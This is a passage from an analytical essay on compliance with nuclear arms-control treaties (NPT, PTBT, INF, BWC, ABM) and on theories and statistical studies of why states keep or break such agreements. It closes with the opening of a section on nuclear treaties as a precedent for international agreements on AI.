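The IAEA inspects only some of the plants in these three countries, and Findlay describes how even these limited inspections nearly broke down in 1981. Pakistan had begun to make its own fuel for a reactor near Karachi, and inspectors could no longer be sure that the reactor wasn't being used to produce plutonium in secret. A similar problem arose in India. The IAEA's Director General told its Board that he could not verify the position in either country, and both governments accepted additional safeguards within about a year.

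The holdouts also made it easier for other countries to violate the treaty. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and gave Libya a bomb design.

### How common violations have been

Besides the five recognised nuclear powers, 186 states have joined the treaty, including North Korea. The IAEA Board has found six of them (3.2 per cent) non-compliant. Adding South Korea and Egypt would raise the figure to 4.3 per cent.

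These percentages make compliance look easier than it was, because most of the parties could not have built a bomb. About 100 have so little nuclear material that the IAEA exempts them from most routine inspection. The six findings of non-compliance amount to about 7 per cent of the remaining 85 or so.

The count also omits undiscovered violations. If the IAEA and national intelligence agencies had caught only half the violators, the true rate would be twice as high. Iraq's programme might have stayed hidden for years longer if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, and Romania's experiment became known only because the regime fell. The IAEA has better tools now, so a large plant would probably be harder to hide, but small experiments could still go undetected.

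The count also excludes governments that have prepared for a bomb without breaking any rule, as Rosecrance predicted in 1968. Japan keeps more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium at home for its power industry, which is over a thousand significant quantities. All of it is under safeguards, and the treaty does not forbid it.

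## How the nuclear powers kept their side of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The five nuclear-weapon states have two main duties under the NPT: not to spread nuclear weapons (Article I) and to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament (Article VI). None of the five is known to have transferred a nuclear weapon since joining, though a Chinese state company supplied Pakistan's nuclear programme, and governments still disagree about whether basing weapons with allies breaches Article I. Their record on Article VI is poorer. Together they own far fewer warheads than in the 1980s, but by late 2026 they had announced no negotiations to limit or abolish the rest.

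### NATO's nuclear sharing

*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 100 to 120 American B61 bombs are in Europe, at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and possibly Britain.

Alberque defends nuclear sharing as part of the original bargain. He writes that in September 1966 Soviet negotiators gave up draft wording that would have banned the "emplacement" of nuclear weapons on allied territory and the training of allied forces to use them. Moscow's later silence about the weapons in Europe may amount to what international lawyers call acquiescence, which means that a state that does not protest when others would expect it to may have to accept the result.

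Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, doubts that Moscow's silence settles the matter. That silence could not bind the other negotiators, even if it bound the Soviet Union, and a negotiating record is good evidence of what a treaty means only if it shows an understanding that all the negotiators shared. The United States published its interpretations on 9 July 1968, eight days after the treaty opened for signature, by which time 56 states had signed. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that his country had signed without knowing about the interpretations.

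The treaty's wording is ambiguous. To "transfer" a bomb can mean to move it from one place to another, which would rule out basing it in Germany, or to hand over possession of it, which would not. "Control" is just as unclear, since an ally that takes part in nuclear planning has some influence over the weapons but does not make the final decision.

Hood finds a clear answer only for wartime, when the United States holds that the treaty would no longer apply. But the treaty lets parties withdraw over "extraordinary events", and that clause would make little sense if such an event, like a war, ended the treaty automatically. In 1985 the parties also agreed that Articles I and II serve to prevent proliferation "under any circumstances". Alberque reports that Rusk and Gromyko agreed in 1966 that "all bets are off" in a general war, but this was again an understanding between two governments.

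Hood is probably right about wartime, but the defenders seem to have the better case on peacetime basing. India complained that the draft did nothing to stop nuclear powers from stationing weapons abroad or training allied troops, so even an opponent of nuclear sharing read the text as allowing both. In 1975 the first review conference declared that all parties had "faithfully observed" Articles I and II, even though both superpowers openly kept weapons on allied soil. Objections grew later, and by 2022 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, was calling nuclear sharing a clear violation. NATO therefore trains in peacetime for something that the treaty probably forbids in war.

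### Russian weapons in Belarus

Russia told the 2022 review conference that NATO's practice was contrary to Articles I and II. Seven months later, in March 2023, President Putin announced that he would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus, which had dropped its constitutional ban on them the year before. Russian instructors began training Belarusian forces that April. Putin said in June that the first warheads had arrived, and President Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus said in December that the transfers were complete. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, still describe Russia as developing the infrastructure for deployment, so it is unclear how many warheads, if any, are there.

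Putin defended the plan to station Russian nuclear weapons in Belarus by saying that the Americans had done the same for decades and that Russia would do it "without violating our obligations". This is hard to reconcile with Russia's statement of 2022. NATO governments have a similar difficulty, because any reading of Article I that permits American bombs in Germany also permits Russian ones in Belarus.

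### Help for other countries' bombs

Some of the most serious help with building nuclear weapons came before the treaty or from governments outside it. In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a sample atomic bomb. It broke the promise two years later, but by then its engineers had helped to design China's uranium enrichment plant. France built Israel's reactor at Dimona and helped with the underground plant that separates plutonium there. In the early 1980s China gave Pakistan a bomb design and, according to Abdul Qadeer Khan, 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for about two bombs. France and China joined the NPT only in 1992, so neither broke it by giving this help.

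The clearest apparent breach by a party came in the mid-1990s, when a Chinese state company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, which fit into the bearings of centrifuges, for a laboratory that the IAEA did not inspect. Article I forbids assisting any non-nuclear state "in any way" to make nuclear weapons, and Pakistan counts as non-nuclear under the treaty. The Clinton administration accepted that China's leaders might not have known about the sale and imposed no sanctions. In May 1996 China promised not to help uninspected nuclear plants.

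American help for British and French weapons did not break Article I's ban on assistance, which is meant only to prevent new nuclear powers. A more arguable case is the main nuclear exporters' decision in 2008 to let India buy reactor fuel, although India has nuclear weapons and keeps some plants closed to inspectors. Critics said that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs. They may well be right, but if Article I covered such indirect effects, it would forbid much ordinary nuclear trade.

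### What "good faith" requires

The International Court of Justice explained what good-faith negotiation requires in 1969, in a dispute over the North Sea seabed. Governments must negotiate with a view to reaching agreement, not "merely to go through a formal process". A government fails this test if it insists on its own position without considering any change to it, but it can pass without reaching an agreement.

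In 1996 the court went further, in an advisory opinion on whether international law ever allows the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split evenly on whether a state might use them when its survival was at stake, and the president's casting vote decided the matter. But they agreed unanimously that states must pursue in good faith "and bring to a conclusion" negotiations on disarmament, so on this reading Article VI requires states to reach a result as well as to try.

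Some scholars think the court read too much into the article, which mentions only pursuing negotiations. The court's opinion was also advisory, so it does not bind anyone. Hood argues that the difference between the two readings hardly matters over time, since governments that really negotiate and compromise will eventually disarm. That seems too hopeful, because two governments can bargain honestly for decades and still not trust each other enough to give up their last weapons. But even the narrower reading requires the five to negotiate, which they have usually not done.

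She also argues that Article VI now makes nuclear sharing unlawful, because governments that had moved steadily towards disarmament would have ended it by now. The argument works better against Russia, which started sharing in 2023, than against the United States, which has far fewer nuclear weapons in Europe than the roughly 7,000 it had there in the early 1970s. Article VI also does not set an order in which weapons must be eliminated.

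### Why nobody can enforce it

Besides self-interest, the superpowers had a practical reason to keep a deadline out of Article VI. No government can promise that its rivals will agree to terms by a certain date. France and China were outside the treaty in 1968, so a fixed date for disarmament would have required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up their weapons while China kept its own.

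The nuclear powers' duty to negotiate disarmament was hard to verify, because negotiations give inspectors little to look at and neither superpower wanted foreigners at its warhead sites. Penalties would also have been hard to impose, since each of the five nuclear powers recognized by the treaty can veto Security Council action against itself.

Courts have not settled whether the nuclear powers have met their duty to negotiate disarmament. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan could proceed, because the others had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the judges split 8–8 on the British case, and the president used his casting vote to dismiss it. The court held that the two countries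 had not had a legal dispute before the Marshall Islands sued, so it never considered whether Britain had broken Article VI.

The treaty's initial term of 25 years gave the non-nuclear states one means of pressure. In 1995 they could have extended it for a short period and made the next extension depend on disarmament. Instead they agreed to extend it indefinitely, in return for promises that included completing a comprehensive test ban by 1996. Since then a dissatisfied state's strongest option has been to leave, which might encourage its neighbours to build nuclear weapons.

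### Fewer warheads

The figure for 1968 combines declassified American numbers with independent estimates for the other countries. The later figures come from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, who keep their count up to date.

| Year | Warheads worldwide | Change since 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | about 39,000 | |
| 1986 (the peak) | about 70,300 | up 80 per cent |
| 2026 | about 12,187 | down 69 per cent |

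The five nuclear-weapon states own about 96 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have the rest, roughly 510 between them.

A fall of more than 80 per cent from the peak is disarmament in the everyday sense, but it does not prove compliance with Article VI, because the article requires negotiation. A government could cut its forces without negotiating, as both superpowers did with many short-range weapons in 1991. The total rose for the first 16 years after the treaty came into force. Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, when the end of the Cold War had left both sides with more weapons than they wanted.

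The total also includes retired warheads that have not yet been dismantled. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), the number of warheads available for use reached a low of 9,272 in 2017 and has risen every year since, to 9,745.

### The complaint and the ban treaty

The nuclear powers read Article VI as a duty that has no deadline, applies to all parties and depends on the state of international security. They cite the reductions as evidence of good faith. Non-nuclear governments reply that the five have since promised more than the article says, above all in 2000, when they gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. According to the United Nations record of a preparatory meeting in 2024, one delegate said that disarmament must not be conditional on the security environment. The complaint is fair, because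 the nuclear powers could always cite some tension as a reason to delay. But they are right that negotiations about the weapons have to address why they keep them.

In July 2017, 122 non-nuclear states voted for a treaty of their own, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in January 2021. Its parties may not make, own, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They also may not let anyone station the weapons on their territory, an issue the NPT left open. More than 70 states have joined the 2017 treaty, but they include none of the nine nuclear-armed states and no NATO member.

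Supporters regard the prohibition treaty as one of the "effective measures" that Article VI calls for. The nuclear powers say it does not address the security reasons for deterrence and could weaken the NPT. There is little sign that it has done so, since its parties have stayed in the NPT and kept their safeguards. So far it binds only countries that had already renounced nuclear weapons, and its supporters mainly hope it will make owning them less respectable.

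### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, though Russia had suspended its participation three years earlier and the two governments had stopped exchanging data. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) notes that the two largest arsenals have no agreed limits for the first time in over fifty years.

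Russia offered to respect the old limits for another year while the two sides explored a new agreement, but the United States did not take up the offer. Washington wants talks that include China. At the 2026 review conference, the Chinese official Sun Xiaobo called this an attempt by the country with "the largest arsenal" to shift its responsibilities, and said that China had "no interest" in such talks. (By the estimates above, Russia's arsenal is slightly larger.)

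China's reluctance to bargain as an equal is understandable, because it has about 620 warheads and the United States has about 5,000. But refusing to talk at all is hard to reconcile with the standard the court set in 1969. China's arsenal is also growing the fastest. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had about 600 warheads a year earlier, and the Pentagon expects it to have about 1,000 by 2030. Kristensen and Korda also count more Chinese launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than American or Russian ones, although many may be empty. China appears to want a force that is more likely to survive a first strike. McNamara would have recognised that as a reason to build, but it does nothing to satisfy Article VI.

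France and Britain, which have smaller arsenals, have also announced expansions and said that they would stop publishing their warhead numbers. Britain did so in 2021, when it raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260, and France did so in 2026.

### The 2026 review conference

Only four of the eleven review conferences since 1975 have agreed on a full final document, and the last three have failed. The latest ended in New York on 22 May 2026. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the final draft forward because he saw there was no consensus.

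The main obstacle to agreement at the 2026 review conference was a draft sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats said the United States insisted on criticising Iran in the text (Flatoff and Kimball, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026). Iran rejected the sentence and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear facilities. The American delegation called Iran a "prolific treaty violator", while Iran accused the United States and its allies of trying to legitimise unlawful attacks (AP, *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement*, 2026). On the last day the United States proposed adopting only the section on improving future reviews, but Russia, China and Iran blocked that too.

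Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional issue also deadlocked the conferences of 2015 and 2022. The 2015 conference failed over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and the 2022 conference over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. He concludes that review conferences should not focus on such issues. But Chatham House suspects that another issue might have blocked the 2026 text if Iran had not. Russia had already objected to passages on North Korea and the Ukrainian plant, and their removal angered South Korea, Japan and several European governments.

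Agreement on the draft would have done little for disarmament, because the five nuclear-weapon states, despite their quarrels, had worked together to remove specific commitments from it. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what they removed, including a successor to New START, a halt to producing fissile material, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle anyone to keep nuclear weapons indefinitely. The final version called only for "constructive dialogue" that could help future talks. Non-nuclear states kept the passage supporting the CTBT despite a US attempt to delete it.

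The failed draft would also have set aside time at the next conference, due in 2031, for other governments to question the nuclear powers in person about their national reports.

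## Why the terms were kept or broken: the cases compared

The agreements of the 1960s have a mixed record. Under both the PTBT and the NPT, governments mostly observed some duties but not others, so the table lists those duties separately. Its ratings are judgements, and "cost" means the military or political value of what a party gave up.

| Agreement or duty | What it demanded | Cost of complying | Visibility of a breach | Observance |
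|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium, 1958 | No tests while the others held off | High | High, except for small underground tests | Kept for nearly three years, then broken |
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | No bases, weapon tests or nuclear explosions | Very low | High | Kept |
| Hotline, 1963 | A working line and prompt delivery | Very low | Immediate | Kept |
| PTBT, 1963: tests | None in the air, in space or under water | Moderate | High | Kept, with one probable exception |
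| PTBT, 1963: debris | None across a border | Moderate | Fairly high | Broken repeatedly |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | No nuclear weapons in orbit | Low | Low | No known breach |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco, 1967 | No nuclear weapons in the region | Low for most, high for Argentina and Brazil | Moderate | No known breach |
| NPT, 1968: non-nuclear states | No nuclear weapons, and safeguards | None for most, high for a few | Low at undeclared sites, higher since the 1990s | Mostly kept, with at least five serious breaches |
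| NPT, 1968: Article I | No transfer of weapons or help in making them | Low | Low for secret help | Mostly kept, with disputes |
| NPT, 1968: Article VI | Negotiations on disarmament in good faith | High | High | Poor |
| Seabed treaty, 1971 | No nuclear weapons fixed to the seabed | Very low | Low | No known breach |

Governments may have complied with the treaties because others would have detected violations, because the terms required little of them, because compliance suited them anyway, or because complying became a habit. More than one of these reasons can apply to the same treaty.

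### Detection and response

Visibility by itself is a poor guide to the record. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium with a public announcement, and both superpowers collected evidence of venting from the other's underground tests. In orbit and on the seabed, where a breach would be much harder to see, there is no evidence that any government has placed a nuclear weapon. (This comparison flatters the treaties that are hard to check, because the table counts an undiscovered breach as compliance.)

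Exposure deters a government only if it expects a response that hurts. In 1961 Soviet leaders knew that the United States would resume testing too, but they had a head start of several months. When tests vented, both sides protested only in private. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the United States typically avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The private protests over venting fit the first claim. The second fits the evidence less well, because American tests vented too, and the United States soon followed the Soviet Union back to testing in 1961.

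Whether such tolerance is dangerous depends on the breach. Paul Nitze, a veteran American arms negotiator, told the Senate that verification is effective if it reveals any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*). A cloud of xenon drifting out of Siberia gave the Soviet Union no military advantage, so by this standard the United States could tolerate it. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker said verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations, which is a harder standard to meet.

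### How much an inspector may see

Governments often refuse to admit inspectors, even though inspections would often make cheating easier to detect. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a trade-off between transparency and security. They argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain why rivals fail to agree, because a state could prove its honesty by opening its territory. But inspectors looking for banned weapons may also learn where the permitted ones are, how few there are, or how to attack them. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement.

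Their model has one state that might arm secretly and another that watches it. In each period an attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the other state detects it with probability *t*. An exposed cheat, or one that has succeeded and shown its new weapons, loses its reward for complying, which can be at most *S*, the amount that the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war. *G* is what the cheat would gain from having the new weapons, compared with being caught and punished. Leaving out the discount for delay, a deal can deter cheating if

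[*p* + *t*(1 − *p*)]*S* ≥ *pG* − *k*.

Suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. If an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, the monitoring state needs to catch about 11 per cent of failed attempts. If the chance is 20 per cent, it needs to catch 31 per cent. Suppose also that any monitoring good enough to catch more than 25 per cent would show the inspectors' government how to win a war. The two states can then make a deal in the first case but not in the second, even though a deal would leave both of them better off.

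Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in a yard that spies could watch. They could not agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain feared inspectors would discover what the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". After 1991, Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces and his security service while the United States was trying to overthrow him. The obstruction made him look guilty even after he had given up his weapons programmes.

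Their third case includes the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union abolished a class of land-based missiles. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its factories. In the second round the negotiators settled for narrower access, including a sensor at one Soviet factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Politics may have mattered as much as the sensor, since Mikhail Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds. Vaynman argues in a later book that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026).

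The trade-off explains much about the 1960s, including why the Soviet government accepted inspectors in Antarctica but resisted them at home. It also fits the IAEA's inspection of reactors, which hold fewer military secrets than missile bases. But Coe and Vaynman also claim that domestic opposition to arms control is a serious obstacle only because the trade-off is usually severe. The Joint Chiefs of Staff are a counterexample, since they opposed a comprehensive test ban even if Soviet compliance was certain. The theory is also better at explaining which limits governments agree to than whether they keep them.

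### Honest mistakes or easy promises

Abram Chayes was the State Department's Legal Adviser when the Senate debated the PTBT. In *On Compliance* (1993), he and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that governments generally mean to keep their treaties, because they negotiate terms that suit them, find it easier to follow an established rule than to reconsider it every time, and feel some obligation to keep a promise. The Chayeses attributed most breaches to ambiguous wording or to a government's inability to do what it promised. They recommended clarifying the rule and helping the government comply, because sanctions are expensive and seldom work.

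George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that compliance was generally high and punishment rare. But they defined a treaty's *depth* as how much it changes what a state would otherwise have done, and argued that most treaties are shallow. Governments sign shallow treaties because they can keep them without enforcement, and avoid deep ones they would be tempted to break. High compliance is therefore weak evidence of how governments would behave under a more demanding treaty. Deeper cuts give a state more to gain by cheating, so deterring it takes stronger punishment.

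The debris rule closely fits Chayes and Chayes's account of noncompliance, because its wording was ambiguous and leaks were unpredictable. But the rule was also partly shallow, because either government could have complied by testing smaller bombs deeper underground, and neither wanted a treaty that required this.

The INF Treaty was much deeper. Hafemeister, who had worked on arms control for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, reports that by May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles able to carry 3,154 warheads, while the United States gave up 856 warheads. The Soviet violations he lists were mostly minor. Crews moved missiles on their launchers when the treaty forbade it, parked some just outside the sites where they were to destroy them, and left two behind at a base. For ten days in March 1990, the Soviets would not let Americans X-ray missiles leaving a factory. Hafemeister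 attributes most of this to sloppiness and arguments over procedure, as Chayes and Chayes would.

A more serious problem was the 72 SS-23 missiles that the Soviet Union had given East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria without declaring them. The American government concluded that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith. Hafemeister thinks the case is less clear, partly because American negotiators had avoided the subject to protect a similar arrangement with West Germany. The treaty's elaborate inspections also fit the argument of Downs and his colleagues that deep agreements need strong enforcement, though inspection is only the first step towards it.

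The size of the sacrifice a duty required fits the table better than visibility does. Governments kept all the duties that required little or very little sacrifice, apart from some disputes over Article I, and most of the duties they clearly failed to keep required them to give up something they valued. This reasoning becomes circular if a promise is judged easy to keep because a government kept it. The PTBT's central ban is a good test because there is evidence from before the signing that it required a sacrifice. The Joint Chiefs had wanted to go on testing in every environment. Both superpowers kept the ban anyway, though the freedom to test underground made that fairly easy.

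### Germ weapons and a radar

Two treaties of 1972 set demanding terms, with very different results. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature that April, bans an entire class of weapons. Its parties may not develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, and they had to destroy any existing stocks within nine months of its entry into force. It provides for no inspections. A party that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

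The United States gave up little by joining the convention. President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in November 1969, partly because nuclear weapons made them unnecessary and partly because poorer countries might find them attractive. The Soviet government instead greatly expanded its programme in the years around the convention's entry into force in 1975, behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on the programme, which prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

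In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the outbreak with the Soviet government, which blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged the violation in 1992. Neither ambiguous terms nor an inability to comply explains it. Fear may be part of the explanation. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy director, later wrote that he had believed the United States was cheating too, until he visited its old facilities in December 1991.

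The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Nixon and Brezhnev signed in May 1972, limited each country to two missile defence sites with 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The treaty also restricted radars, because a large radar takes years to build and could guide interceptors across a whole country. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward. Each side would use its national technical means to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's means of doing the same.

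In 1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of miles from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The United States made the radar an obstacle to a new treaty on strategic weapons, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it was a violation. In 1993 the President reported to Congress that there was a plan to turn it into a furniture factory. Soviet planners had apparently chosen the site because building further north would have cost more. Hafemeister calls the radar a clear-cut breach but not a militarily significant one, because it would have done little to help shoot down American missiles.

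The Soviet Union broke a reasonably clear rule in both treaties, but satellites could detect the radar before it was working, while a germ laboratory looked like a vaccine factory. To tell the difference, inspectors would have had to enter many military and commercial sites, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off would have been severe. But the treaties differed in more than how easily violations could be detected. The historian John Maurer shows in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that the Nixon administration pursued the ABM Treaty for disarmament, stability and military advantage at once. The treaty therefore had support from people who disagreed about almost everything else. The Soviet government also had a reason to preserve the treaty as a whole, because it limited a technology in which the Soviets feared American superiority.

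Attempts to measure verification across many treaties have not settled how much it matters. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100, using features such as the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. The INF Treaty scored 53.7, the Biological Weapons Convention 18.8, the Antarctic Treaty 17.4 and the seabed treaty 13.8. The scores came from a two-day research event, and the researchers chose the weights themselves. Oddly, the Antarctic Treaty, which lets inspectors go anywhere in Antarctica, scored below the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Still, governments have kept the Antarctic and seabed treaties as far as anyone can tell, so weak verification did not lead to cheating where nobody much wanted the weapons.

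### Interests and habits

A treaty can serve a party's interests even when it requires the party to give up something useful. Atmospheric tests were useful to both superpowers, but each preferred to stop them as long as the other did too. If interests explain compliance, behaviour should change when interests do, and it often has. Khrushchev resumed testing when he saw more to gain from it, and Argentina and Brazil accepted the Tlatelolco obligations after they had lost interest in a bomb. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty, because he wanted a missile defence that the treaty forbade.

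Bush gave the six months' notice that the treaty required, so his withdrawal was lawful. Governments that can withdraw lawfully have less reason to cheat, so withdrawal clauses may make compliance rates look better without making commitments last longer. But Bush could have stretched the treaty's wording instead, as some of Reagan's officials had tried to do. The fact that he left openly suggests that the text still constrained him.

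The effect of habits and norms is harder to isolate. The best evidence comes from governments that refrained from testing without a binding obligation. France and China stopped atmospheric testing without joining the PTBT. Since 1998 only North Korea has openly exploded a nuclear device, although the comprehensive test ban treaty is not in force. Self-interest could also explain much of this restraint, since the established nuclear powers already have plenty of test data.

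*State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* (Kaplow, 2014) gives a more precise version of the argument, based on what governments learn from each other's behaviour. It starts from the idea that each state finds compliance worthwhile only if enough other states comply. Suppose a government will renounce nuclear weapons as long as at least 90 per cent of the other parties do. If it expects 95 per cent to comply, it complies too. If the discovery of several secret programmes then lowers its estimate to 85 per cent, it starts to cheat, although the treaty's text and inspections have not changed.

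Kaplow tested this with data on violations of the non-proliferation rules and found strong support for it. The mechanism works in both directions, so better inspections that uncover more cheating could lead to more cheating. It should also work only where one state's compliance affects another's interests, as it does with weapons but mostly does not with human rights. North Korea's departure from the NPT is a partial counterexample, because it badly damaged the treaty's record and yet no other party has left. Kaplow's theory allows for this, since one violation may not be enough to make any other government stop complying.

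### Compliance is not effect

How well a treaty was observed does not show how much difference it made. Its effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. The seabed treaty may have had perfect compliance and almost no effect. The PTBT greatly reduced fallout even though both superpowers broke its debris rule, and the INF Treaty removed thousands of warheads despite violations.

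The NPT has attracted the most statistical work on this question. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 quantitative studies. Six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that the results are hard to interpret because weapons programmes are secret, so researchers disagree about which states had one and when. There are also so few cases that reclassifying two or three can change a result.

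The deeper problem is that governments choose whether to join. Suppose that 80 of 100 imaginary states have no interest in a bomb, the other 20 each have a 50 per cent chance of seeking one, and the treaty changes nobody's behaviour. If 78 of the uninterested states and 8 of the interested ones join, about 4 of the 86 members (5 per cent) will seek a bomb, compared with about 6 of the 14 non-members (43 per cent). Non-members would be about nine times as likely as members to seek a bomb, even though the treaty had no effect.

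Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Their unit of analysis is the country-year (one country in one year). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, matched members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures, and compared the pairs. They estimated that non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance per year of starting to pursue nuclear weapons, and members a 1.14 per cent chance.

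These figures apply to states already at high risk, a condition that CSIS leaves out. They could not be averages for all states, because 1.14 per cent a year across 186 non-nuclear members would mean about two new weapons programmes every year. If the yearly chances stayed constant, about 75 per cent of high-risk states outside the treaty would start a programme within 20 years, compared with about 20 per cent of those inside it.

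Matching can correct only for differences that researchers can measure, and a government that privately wants a bomb has strong reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. CSIS considers their study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that anyone can identify the treaty's causal effect from these data.

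Comparing members with non-members also misses some of the treaty's effects. Export controls and diplomatic pressure affect non-members too, and a country may feel less need for a bomb because its neighbour has joined. A study summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative found that the non-proliferation regime discourages states from starting a programme but makes those that already have one less likely to give it up. That may be another selection effect, since a government that starts a bomb programme despite the treaty is probably more determined than most.

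Kaplow's *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), which combines several statistical tests with government archives, reaches a fairly favourable conclusion about the NPT. According to the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf's summary, the book finds that the treaty slowed proliferation, although governments enforced it inconsistently and it helped some states to acquire the means of making a bomb. One chapter examines why states joined and uses Australia as an example. In that case, the treaty's effect is difficult to separate from the effect of who was in office. John Gorton had wanted to keep the nuclear option, and Gough Whitlam's new government ratified the treaty within two months of taking office. Whitlam might have given up the option anyway, but the treaty made it harder for a later prime minister to take it back.

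### Kennedy's forecast

At a press conference on 21 March 1963, Kennedy said he could imagine a president in the 1970s facing a world in which "15 or 20 or 25 nations" had nuclear weapons. There were four nuclear powers at the time. By the end of the 1970s there were six or seven, depending on whether one counts India, which had tested a device but not built an arsenal. Today there are nine. People often credit the NPT with keeping the number below Kennedy's figures.

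Kennedy's forecast is a weak baseline because he was warning about what might happen if efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons failed, and he had a test ban to promote. His numbers were also higher than his Defense Department's list supported. McNamara had named eight countries that might soon acquire the weapons, which would have made twelve nuclear powers in all.

That list is a better test of the forecast because it names countries. China, India, Israel and South Africa built nuclear weapons, all while outside the NPT. Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany did not build them, and all four joined the treaty in the 1970s. Pakistan and North Korea also built nuclear weapons but were not on the list. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and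 its safeguards. North Korea may be an exception, since American intelligence thought it might have had one or two bombs before it left the treaty.

But Australia, Japan and West Germany also had American protection, and Sweden had largely abandoned its plans for a bomb by the time it signed, partly because its armed forces wanted the money for other weapons. The treaty probably made these countries' decisions easier to keep and easier for neighbours to believe. It can't be credited with all four decisions, still less with the whole difference between the 25 nuclear states Kennedy thought possible and today's nine.

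## The treaties as a precedent for agreements on AI

Advocates of international limits on AI often cite the nuclear agreements as evidence that rivals can jointly restrain a dangerous technology. Analysts have compared AI to more than fifty things, including electricity and the Industrial Revolution, but the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* in War on the Rocks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. These works draw on very different parts of that history, so an objection to one proposal may not apply to another.

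Developers train a large AI model by running text and other data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. The total amount of calculation is called compute, and more compute has generally produced more capable models. The weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone who obtains the file can copy it.

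### What the proposals copy

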